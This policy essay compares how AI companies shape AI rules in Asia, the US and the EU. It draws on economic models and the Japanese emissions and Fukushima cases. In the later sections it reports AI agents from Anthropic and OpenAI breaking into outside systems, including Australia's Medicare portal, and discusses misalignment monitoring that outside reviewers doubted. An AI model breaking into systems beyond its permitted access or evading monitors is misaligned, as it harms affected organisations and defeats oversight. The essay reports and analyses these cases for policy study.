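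The two consumer-side members wanted more substantial changes. Kondo asked for more on the user's point of view and on sexual content, and Kimura asked for guidance on deleting personal data that companies no longer need. The chair called these points important for future work. This one exchange doesn't prove that the panel favours companies, because KDDI's note was much easier to grant and publication was only six weeks away. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it does, because the ministry gave the draft text only to members.

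Company text enters the guidelines more openly through their annex, which contains examples of how particular firms govern AI. The ministry's plan for the revision included adding more examples and considering companies' answers under the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative that Japan launched in 2023. Participants in its reporting framework describe their own AI risk management in a common questionnaire, and 25 organisations had joined by March 2026. A Japanese firm that describes its testing there is also supplying possible material for the guidelines it will later follow.

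The panel's chair, Hirano Susumu, seems comfortable with this. He told the February meeting that it would be desirable for companies to build a de facto standard by exchanging good practice. That is close to the path from company practice to law that 정 expected in Korea.

Japan has not yet taken the last step. Its AI Promotion Act came fully into force in September 2025. According to the law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026) in *日本の AI 法制*, effectively only Article 7 of the Act's 28 articles is addressed to companies. The Act contains no penalties. In a policy issued under Article 13, the government asks companies to act voluntarily and to use international norms and existing guidelines, so most of what it expects of them is set out in documents such as the AI Guidelines for Business.

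In the ministry's latest survey, 81% of respondents knew of the guidelines and 46% had used them. Those figures are probably higher than the national average, since the ministry surveyed members of five industry associations. One comment was that nothing compels firms to comply, and that those that do should get some reward.

Voluntary guidelines can still gain force when other standards adopt them. Ochiai Takafumi, a lawyer on the panel, pointed out that the safety standards used by Japan's financial sector already include parts of the guidelines. One Asia Lawyers adds that the government committed in its basic plan of July 2026 to keep reviewing the Act.

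This fits the older Japanese pattern, in which officials met an industry's firms as a group. Nothing in the February minutes suggests that the guidelines were modeled on one company's framework. SoftBank, which trains language models from scratch, described how it had built the guidelines into its internal rules, risk checks and audits. Because the panel includes eleven companies, several of them direct competitors, a text that closely followed one firm's framework would have trouble winning approval. The greater risk is that the panel will settle on practices that all eleven already follow.

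### Taiwan: no incumbent to copy

Taiwan's AI Basic Act took effect on 14 January 2026 and has only 20 clauses, as Stanford FSI's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* notes. Li and Hsiung write in *AI Watch* that it sets out principles for the government to follow but does not impose obligations on the private sector. Companies in Taiwan therefore have less to gain from influencing this law than companies in Korea have from influencing theirs.

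In Taiwan, the state wrote the first draft. The Ministry of Digital Affairs says the National Science and Technology Council, the government's science policy body, planned the drafting in 2024 and consulted industry, officials and academics. The ministry took over the legislative work in 2025. A public body also went first in the chip era, but ITRI's laboratories took the lead then, rather than a policy council.

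Most of the detail will come later, from several places. The digital ministry has to develop what Baker McKenzie (2026) calls an "internationally aligned" risk classification framework, and Morrison Foerster lists version 1.0 as issued. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that government agencies had to assess the risks of their own AI use by July 2026. The government also has two years from January 2026 to fix gaps and inconsistencies in existing laws, according to Law.asia's *AI Basic Act*. Any binding duties for companies are likely to appear in sector-specific rules.

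The digital ministry has also had a centre for evaluating AI products and systems since December 2023. If an institute like ITRI influences Taiwan's AI rules, it will more likely do so through test methods than through legal text, which the ministries have kept control of. Engineers who choose how to test a system for accuracy or bias can decide much that the law leaves open.

Taiwan has no dominant model developer, and the incumbents that help write its standards are in other industries. Chipmakers there have helped write a security standard for chip-making equipment, a subject they know better than any ministry, but TSMC's engineers have no comparable knowledge of how a language model fails. The companies with the strongest interest in AI rules are probably the banks, hospitals and manufacturers that use the technology, and they don't publish frontier safety frameworks for officials to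 copy.

Taiwan may still adopt text from foreign companies. The obvious sources for a classification aligned with international practice are European and American. If those sources already contain the practices of Anthropic or Google DeepMind, Taiwan will import them indirectly. This would give no Taiwanese firm an advantage, but Taiwan's officials would not have negotiated the terms.

### Company policies become law

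Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each document commits its company to stronger safeguards once a model comes close to a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

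The Seoul commitments turned this practice into an international promise, which twenty companies eventually signed, and laws followed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine texts, including state bills, the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice. All nine require a company to have a safety framework, publish it, assess its models' risks and reduce them. CSIS finds that the toughest American bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law".

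California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the clearest example. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and holds them accountable for the commitments in it. In endorsing the bill, Anthropic wrote that it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, ended up with the same scope as SB 53. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs by developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) reports that New York has already begun registering the covered companies, although the Act does not take effect until 2027.

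This is much stronger evidence of company influence than anything in Korea's Article 32. Several companies shared the practice before it became law, and one of them publicly described the law as making it official. SB 53 is still not a copy in the narrow sense. Its computing threshold goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order, and it requires security measures, which were missing from the framework for legislators that Anthropic proposed in 2025.

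CSIS calls the process coevolution and attributes it largely to the same people and companies taking part everywhere. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, backed California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code.

The EU reached a similar result without putting companies in charge of the drafting. Its AI Act broadly requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. It leaves the detail to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies and others. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the Act's requirements whether or not they sign. CSIS cites a 2025 comparison by Oxford researchers that found a great deal of agreement between the code and companies' published frameworks.

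Companies and legislators disagreed most about outside evaluation, and industry opposition weakened the requirement in New York, California and the EU. An early version of New York's RAISE Act required it, but the signed text dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, leaving developers to disclose whether they had used an outside evaluator. The EU code kept the duty but allows exceptions, for instance when a model is similar to one already judged safe. Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory in SB 315 in 2026 despite industry opposition.

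### How a threshold changed along the way

The word "threshold" appears at nearly every stage from the first company policies to the latest proposals for federal law, but its meaning changes. The table shows what it means in each of six texts.

| Text | What the threshold is | Who decides whether a model has crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies, 2023–24 | A dangerous capability that calls for stronger safeguards | The company |
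| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A level of severe risk that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards | The company |
| EU code, 2025 | Tiers of systemic risk, with criteria for accepting each | The company, under the EU's supervision |
| SB 53, 2025 | The company's own thresholds, plus a legal definition of catastrophe: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The company, which must publish its method |
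| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | A significant risk of catastrophic harm that remains despite safeguards | The company and an outside evaluator, with a government agency reviewing their findings |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on SB 53's scale | A federal court |

In the company policies, a threshold marks the point at which staff must act. Legislators needed a threshold that an outsider could apply, and gradually settled on numbers. The defunct SB 1047 counted mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Several later bills set the threshold at 100 deaths and $1 billion. The final text of SB 53 lowered the number of people to 50, and New York, Illinois and a Massachusetts bill then did the same.

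Those numbers defined which risks a developer had to examine and report. In the bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026, almost the same numbers define when the government may stop a model. A high figure does little harm in a reporting rule, because a company that looks for ways its model could kill 50 people will probably notice some that could kill ten. But to stop a model, the government has to show a court that the harm would be that large.

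### The accord and the bill of 2026

By 2026 the US federal government was relying on voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June invited companies to give officials access to new models before release. More than two dozen advocates later asked for more openness about that framework, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies will be choosing their auditors before the standards exist.

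Congress already had its own bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a draft in June 2026 and introduced in July. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft covered incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification, and would have blocked some state laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but argued that it overrode so many state laws that it would do more harm than good as written.

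Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own text, which Politico published on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying the text "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". Anthropic had published that framework in June, so anyone can compare the two documents.

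The June framework grew out of company policy. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on risk reports, on what the company may redact from them, and on external review. In its framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that the law require all three from every large developer. The company counted publishing the framework as meeting its own goal of giving policymakers a roadmap. Anthropic also proposes covering models from 10²⁵ FLOPs, a tenth of California's threshold, and much of the framework would have made the law stricter than SB 53.

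The October text is weaker than the framework on three important points.

In June Anthropic warned that companies might shop around for the most lenient evaluator. It recommended published standards and suggested exploring licences, ratings and, in some cases, random assignment. Under the bill, evaluators register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves, and developers may pay them as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

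The June framework offered several options for stopping a model. An agency might impose remedies itself or might have to go to court, and Anthropic suggested temporary measures for cases of imminent catastrophe. Under the bill, a model could be blocked only if the danger is imminent. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill requires the court to weigh the harm a blocking order would do, but not the harm of leaving the model available.

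Anthropic had shown a similar preference in 2024, when it proposed changes to SB 1047 and asked for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Readers debated that passage in the LessWrong thread *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*.

Anthropic wrote in June that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. The bill would override SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315, and would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. It does not seem to meet Anthropic's condition, because it sets no standards for evaluators.

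Hashim credits the bill with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models escaping their developer's control and automated AI research. But the bill gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards later, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Anthropic responded within days. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said policymakers had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". He also said it left out things Anthropic would eventually like to see in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the statement at length and argues that a company shows what it would accept when it circulates a bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports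 that the company conceded its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

On 7 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged mistakes in the process, saying that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

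Drafting the bill involved more choices than the word "translation" suggests. The June framework listed several ways to stop a dangerous model and left policymakers to choose among them. A bill has to specify one, and the company chose it in a draft meant for only a few congressional offices. The public could compare the draft with the framework because someone leaked the draft. Officials who accept a company's help with drafting should therefore check the legal text against the company's published framework, because the company's reputation for safety rests on the framework, but only the legal text will become law.

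### Who drafts, who adopts and how binding it is

The circulated bill is the only text compared below that a company drafted itself, and no legislature has adopted it. Companies contributed less directly to the binding laws, mostly through their existing practices and their comments on drafts.

| Jurisdiction and text | Who drafts | Who adopts | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea: AI Basic Act and its guidelines | Public and semi-public institutes, with an expert task force | National Assembly (Act); Ministry of Science and ICT (guidelines) | The Act is binding, though fines are on hold for at least a year; the guidelines are not |
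| Japan: AI Guidelines for Business | Two ministries and their expert panels, with company employees as members | The ministries, after the parent council's approval | Voluntary, under an Act without penalties |
| Taiwan: AI Basic Act | Science council, then the digital ministry | Legislative Yuan | Binds the government; no duties for private companies |
| EU: Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI | Independent experts, with comments from companies and others | Companies, by signing it | Voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply either way |
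| California and New York: SB 53 and RAISE | State legislators, with comments from companies and experts | State legislatures and governors | Binding on the largest developers |
| US federal: White House accord | Unclear | President Trump and AI companies | Voluntary |
| US federal: the bill Anthropic circulated | Anthropic | Nobody so far | No legal force |

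## What a regulator learns when the firm writes the first draft

Companies contributed to most of the rules compared above, and officials had a good reason to let them. A developer knows things about its product's risks and costs that its regulator does not, and most of that knowledge is in internal records that outsiders cannot search.

### The case for letting the firm draft

A company tests a model for months before anyone outside sees it, and some models are never released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an internal model called Model 2. The company has no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A ministry working from public sources would have written its rules without knowing that such a model existed.

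In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on its contractors' chats. An official who knew this would require companies to check how well a safeguard works and also that it is switched on, a check the official probably wouldn't think of otherwise.

Incident records are just as hard to reach from outside. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, after a request from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, led it to notice that the first scan had missed some transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, which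 no ministry could have done, and found no other case as serious.

The third kind of knowledge is how much work a rule requires. Re-evaluating a model after every update might take an afternoon or occupy a team for weeks, depending on how the company built its tests. Officials who guess wrong can create a duty that nobody can carry out, and then have to punish everyone or leave it unenforced. They can also leave definitions unclear, as Japan's ministries did with fine-tuning.

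Drafting also constrains the company, because it will struggle to argue later that a test it proposed in writing is impossible.

Regulators need what companies know, but they may not learn it from a company's draft, because the company can choose what to include.

### Advice from a biased expert

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much an expert will reveal to a decision-maker who wants something slightly different. Economists call this setting cheap talk because the expert can make claims freely and without proof.

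Suppose a model's risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The firm knows the number and the regulator does not. The regulator wants the strictness of the rule to equal the risk. The firm also wants stricter rules for riskier models, but its preferred strictness is always lower than the regulator's by a fixed amount, b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the strictness it gets and the strictness it wants. Both sides know this setup, including the value of b.

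If b = 0.05 and the true risk is 0.60, the firm wants a strictness of 0.55 and would report that number to a regulator that believed whatever it heard. A regulator that expected this would add 0.05 back, so the firm would report 0.50, the regulator would add more, and so on. The firm can therefore communicate only in broad categories, not exact numbers. A category works if the firm would rather report it truthfully than report the next one down, which would lead to a rule too lenient even for the firm.

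The boundaries between categories therefore lie at the risks where the firm is indifferent between two reports. In *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) derives an equation for these cut points when the expert wants more than the decision-maker does. If the equation is reversed for a firm that wants less, each category is 4b narrower than the one below it. With N categories and a top category of width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be greater than zero, N categories are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1.

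When b = 0.05, the firm can convey at most three categories, because 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1, and it equals 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four. The three categories are about 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13 wide, and the regulator sets strictness at the midpoint of the one the firm reports.

| Firm's report | True risk | Strictness the regulator sets |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
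| High | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

A report of "low risk" covers more than half the scale, so the regulator learns little from it. A model with a true risk of 0.50 falls in that range and gets a rule about half as strict as it should be. A report of "high risk" narrows the range a great deal, and the regulator can believe it because the firm would have reported a lower risk if that were profitable.

The number of categories falls quickly as the firm's and the regulator's interests diverge. At b = 0.01 there are seven. At b = 0.1 there are two, and "low" covers everything up to 0.7. At b = 0.25 and above there is only one, so the regulator learns nothing from the firm's report.

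A regulator can sometimes do better by committing to adopt a firm's draft unchanged than by revising it. With b = 0.05, the regulator's average squared error is 0.083 without advice and 0.016 with the three categories. If it bound itself to adopt the draft, the firm would write down the strictness it wanted. Every rule would be 0.05 too lenient, but the squared error would be only 0.0025. The economist Wouter Dessein made the general argument about managers and their better-informed subordinates in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). In the version used here, adopting the draft unchanged gives a smaller error than taking advice whenever b is below 0.25.

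A ministry that copies a company's template could, in principle, end up with better rules than one that consults the company and then decides for itself. If a firm expects officials to tighten its draft, it will write a softer one, and officials will learn less from it about the true risk.

A ministry would be rash to rely on this result. The regulator has to know that b, the gap between the firm's interests and the public's, is small, but in practice officials have to guess it from the firm's behaviour. The errors also all go in the same direction, which matters if a rule that is slightly too lenient does far more damage than one that is slightly too strict. And a ministry that has promised not to edit the firm's draft has no remedy if it finds that the gap is larger than it thought.

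The American bills offer some clues to b. Developers accepted laws requiring them to publish safety frameworks, which they were already doing, but industry fought compulsory outside evaluation. A legislature can probably trust what companies tell it about publishing frameworks more than what they tell it about outside evaluation. This means b is a property of a particular rule rather than of a company, so a single template can be informative in one chapter and nearly useless in the next.

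In a developmental state, a ministry may want growth as much as the firm does. The gap between their interests, b, is then small, so the firm has little reason to mislead the ministry. The ministry should learn more than a stricter regulator would, though it will do less with the information. But Minamata suggests that a firm may withhold information even from a sympathetic ministry. Chisso kept its cat experiment secret although MITI was about as sympathetic as a regulator could be. A report to MITI might have reached the health ministry, the victims or a court, whose interests were very different from MITI's.

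### A second expert

A regulator can also consult someone other than the firm. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied a decision-maker who consults two fully informed experts, one after the other. They found that consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but consulting both always helps if their biases are opposed. With opposed biases and a further round for rebuttal, the decision-maker may learn the whole truth.

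Wolitzky illustrates the logic with a simpler arrangement in which two experts report at the same time. The decision-maker believes them if they agree. If they disagree, it picks an action so extreme that both dislike it, so neither gains by distorting the truth while the other is honest. This depends on both experts seeing the risk perfectly, so that any disagreement must come from a lie.

Real experts make honest mistakes about what they observe. Lu (2017) allows for these errors and finds that a decision-maker can no longer learn the full truth from the experts. Consulting several experts still helps, ideally ones with small biases in opposite directions.

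This is discouraging for committees made up mostly of developers. If every company on Japan's panel would like a lighter rule, adding a twelfth to the existing eleven brings little new information about risk, however fiercely the companies compete. A twelfth may still add information about costs, since the companies could disagree about those. The panel's two consumer-side members have the opposite bias, but neither has seen a developer's test results, so they don't meet the model's other condition of being informed. A regulator needs an expert who is both informed and opposed, such as a rival that would gain from a strict rule, an outside evaluator with real access or a safety institute able to run its own tests.

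### Proof, reputation and dealing again

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert can't prove its claims, meets the regulator only once and has no reputation to lose. None of these assumptions holds in practice, and relaxing them mostly helps the regulator.

What a regulator learns depends most on whether firms can prove their claims. If the regulator knows that a firm has test results it could show, withholding them looks suspicious. The firm with the safest model will show its results to avoid being lumped in with the rest. Officials then think worse of the firms that stayed silent, so the next safest shows its results too, and so on until only the firm with the least safe model has anything to hide. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

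The argument fails when a company may have an innocent reason for silence, such as protecting a trade secret or a security flaw. It also fails if the regulator doesn't know that the evidence exists, as with the tsunami estimates that regulators lacked before the Fukushima accident of 2011. And a company that must disclose every result has an incentive not to run tests that might turn out badly, so a drafter should specify which tests the company has to run.

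Reputation matters because companies deal with the same officials repeatedly. A company that misleads a ministry about a guideline may find officials less receptive when it next asks for subsidised computing power. This discourages deception only if the ministry eventually learns the truth, which takes far longer with safety tests than it did with exports. Long relationships also give officials something to lose, so a ministry that will soon need its national champion again may prefer not to know that the company lied.

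### Japan's limit on nitrogen oxides

Japan's car-emission limits of the 1970s are a good test of these ideas because it eventually became clear who had been right. The Environment Agency's annual white papers give the limits and dates.

In October 1972 the agency announced that it would follow the strict American targets of the 1970 Clean Air Act. Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions would have to fall from 1975. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, would have to fall to an average of 1.2 grams per kilometre in 1975 and to 0.25 in 1976, a cut of almost four-fifths in a single year.

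The same month, Honda announced the CVCC, an engine that burned a lean mixture of fuel and air cleanly by igniting it from a small extra chamber. According to Honda's company history, tests by the US Environmental Protection Agency that December confirmed that the engine met the American limits for 1975, which the big American makers had called unrealistic. Honda was a latecomer to cars and far smaller than Toyota or Nissan, and it stood to gain from a rule that its larger rivals would find hard to meet.

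The agency questioned the makers in 1974. Toyota and Nissan, the two largest, said the 0.25-gram limit was unachievable. Honda and Toyo Kogyo, which made Mazda cars, said they could cut nitrogen oxides much further than the large makers considered possible. Seven big-city governments, including Tokyo's and Osaka's, did not want to rely on the national process, so they appointed their own panel. It questioned the makers separately, compared their answers and concluded that the limit was technically achievable.

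In December 1974 the agency's advisory council nevertheless recommended a two-year delay. From 1976 lighter cars had to meet an interim limit of 0.6 grams and heavier ones 0.85. The agency then set up a group of specialists to follow the makers' progress, and in 1976 it confirmed the original limit of 0.25 grams. That limit took effect for new models in April 1978, and Toyota, Nissan and the other makers all met it.

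| Applies from | Average limit on nitrogen oxides, petrol cars (g/km) |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 1.2 |
| 1976, as planned in 1972 | 0.25 |
| 1976, as adopted | 0.6 for lighter cars, 0.85 for heavier ones |
| 1978 | 0.25 |

The episode fits the theory rather well. "Unattainable" from a company that would bear the cost is the equivalent of "low risk" in the model. The company would say it in a wide range of circumstances, so officials learned little from it. Honda's claims were informative because Honda had the opposite interest and the knowledge to support them. Officials could also test its engine on a bench, so they didn't have to take Honda's word for it.

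However, the large makers' objections had some basis. No company, including Honda, had a car ready for mass production at 0.25 grams in 1974, and a hard 1976 deadline might have caused a shortage of cars. Toyota and Nissan were wrong that the limit could not be met, but they may have been right that 1976 was too early. A regulator would have dropped the limit if it had trusted them completely, and might have kept a deadline that no maker could meet if it had ignored them.

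The council knew about the smaller makers' progress when it recommended the delay, so better information did not settle the matter either. Rivals and the city panel probably made it harder to abandon the target after postponing it, since nobody could credibly argue any longer that it was unachievable.

The car industry also had an advantage over AI because exhaust emissions, the quantity in dispute, were easy to measure. Anyone with the right equipment could run a car through the official driving cycle and weigh the emissions.

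### When the public version looks better than the private one

AI regulators usually see a written argument from the company. Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those pursuing aims the developer didn't intend) as "low", up from "very low" in February. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that claim for METR using the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one.

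They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable of catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples withheld from the public gave them a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring than the published evidence would have.

A ministry that used the public report as a regulatory template would have started from the more flattering account. It might have copied a monitoring system into its guideline as good practice without seeing the examples that made informed readers doubt it. The omission need not have been dishonest, since describing exactly how monitoring fails could help a person or a model evade it. But because there can be an innocent reason like this for leaving something out, officials cannot assume that a gap in a document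 is bad news.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report and did not independently examine the models or the monitoring. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact their review. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions, but a regulator should not depend on an evaluator whose findings the company can suppress.

Anthropic gave METR wider access that autumn for a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research, but this time the company used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its overall conclusions and state where they depended on redacted material, so readers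 at least knew that something was missing and roughly what it concerned.

The wider access also changed what the reviewers could conclude. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk was low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two informed parties with much the same evidence could not agree on whether a model had reached the threshold that was supposed to trigger action, and a regulator that based a rule on that threshold would face the same ambiguity.

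Redaction is sometimes harmless. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared redacted and unredacted drafts and found the redactions justified on balance. Establishing this required an outside reviewer with access to both versions.

A company's document can also make a sound conclusion look weak. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR (2026) found problems with the survey's size and framing, and also found that the report had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Officials with no tests of their own would have had to either accept the conclusion on the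 basis of a poor argument or reject it even though it was correct.

### How long it took Australia to find out

The company knows in advance when its risk reports are due. Incidents are a harder test of whether it will share what it knows, because nobody outside the company is expecting a report.

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that the company was running internally to research medical spending broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Documents released in parliament in November show what happened next, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out the timeline.

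| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

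The delay had three causes. For up to 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know about the incident, which it found only by going back over what it described as billions of test and training runs. It then knew for at least another 29 days without telling the agency. The government took the last nine days to pass the news from a security inbox to ministers.

OpenAI sent its message to an address meant for tip-offs from the public and labelled it a "security vulnerability". It explained in the message that an OpenAI model had found the weakness and used it to read files. But the label and the address put the message in the queue for routine bug reports, where nobody read it for about 36 hours. Like "low risk" in the cheap-talk model, a broad category can be accurate and still hide how serious something is.

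Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported a similar case in Fortune, in which OpenAI did not disclose that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki, and confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks.

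A company sometimes learns what its AI agent has done only after outsiders do. Sources quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said OpenAI did not notice its agent's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI.

A national champion might have reported the breach sooner than OpenAI, which was not drafting Australia's rules and had no long relationship with the agency to protect. But the case shows how much it matters when a reporting deadline starts to run, a detail that a drafting committee could easily treat as minor. Korea's draft notice gives developers seven days to report a serious incident. If a similar deadline had applied in Australia from the day OpenAI recorded the breach, the agency would have heard by about 19 August, three weeks earlier than it did.

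That would not have affected the first 54 days. A deadline that starts when the company finds out gives it no reason to look sooner, so the rule also has to require the company to search its records regularly. Companies know best how often such searches are practical, but they would also have to pay for them. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and will have to settle both points.

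## How the drafting firm's interests enter the rule

One line in a rule determines whether a reporting deadline runs from an incident or from its discovery. A developer that writes the first draft can choose the version that is cheaper for it and give a sound technical reason, and officials may never realise there was another option. Drafting is one of several ways a firm's interests can enter a rule, and each leaves different evidence.

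### Five channels and the evidence for them

A firm can set the agenda by publishing work that determines which risks officials think about before drafting begins. It can also write text that officials adopt, put its staff on the committee, or exchange personnel with the regulator.

The fifth channel is a shared outlook. The legal scholar James Kwak called it cultural capture in his chapter on American financial regulators before the 2008 crisis, published in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. He argued that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. Cultural capture requires no bribe or even a request, and it is the hardest of the five channels to prove because the officials sincerely believe what they say.

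| Channel | Evidence that would show it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Officials take up the firm's list of risks and omit what it omits | Both took the list from an international text |
| Supplying the draft | Matching peculiarities of wording, or a written request for text | Officials had already decided and only wanted help with the wording |
| Staffing the committee | The committee decides differently from a similar body without firms | Only the firms employ people who know the subject |
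| Exchanging personnel | An official treats a past or future employer better than its rivals | The employer had the better case |
| Shared outlook | Officials keep the industry's view after independent evidence turns against it | The new evidence was still weak |

Evidence in the middle column shows influence, which alone does not establish capture. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as industry influence that produces a policy outcome against the public interest. Under this definition, neither a bad rule that officials wrote by themselves nor a good rule that a company wrote for them is capture. Carpenter and Moss use a stricter definition that also requires intent.

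AI rules are too new for anyone to know their outcomes. Japan's nuclear safety rules are much older, and several public inquiries have examined how officials and power companies wrote them.

### The utilities explain why a blackout can't last

A reactor needs cooling for days after it shuts down, and most of the pumps that cool it run on alternating current. A plant that loses both its outside power lines and its emergency generators is in a station blackout. When Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission reviewed its design guidelines in 1990, it explicitly ruled out the need to plan for a long blackout, according to the private Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident in *The Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Disaster* (2014). The Nuclear Safety Commission expected workers to repair the lines or the generators quickly, and designers in practice planned for about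 30 minutes without power. The United States had required each plant since 1988 to show that it could cope with a blackout for a set number of hours.

In 1991 the Nuclear Safety Commission set up a working group to look at blackouts again, which included staff from two utilities, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) and Kansai Electric. In 1992 the group's secretariat asked the utilities to write out why the guidelines did not need to cover long blackouts. The group reported in 1993, and the guidelines stayed as they were. The commission did not publish the report until July 2011, four months after the accident at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant.

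Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed its own commission (NAIIC) to investigate the accident. The commission's 2012 report called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people should have foreseen and prevented, and described the relationship between TEPCO and the regulator as capture. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* quotes the commission's finding that regulators would "explicitly ask about the operators' intentions" whenever they planned a new rule. The quoted passage gives the blackout request as an example and attributes it to the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the regulator at the time of the accident. The government created NISA only in 2001, so the 1992 request must have come from its predecessors.

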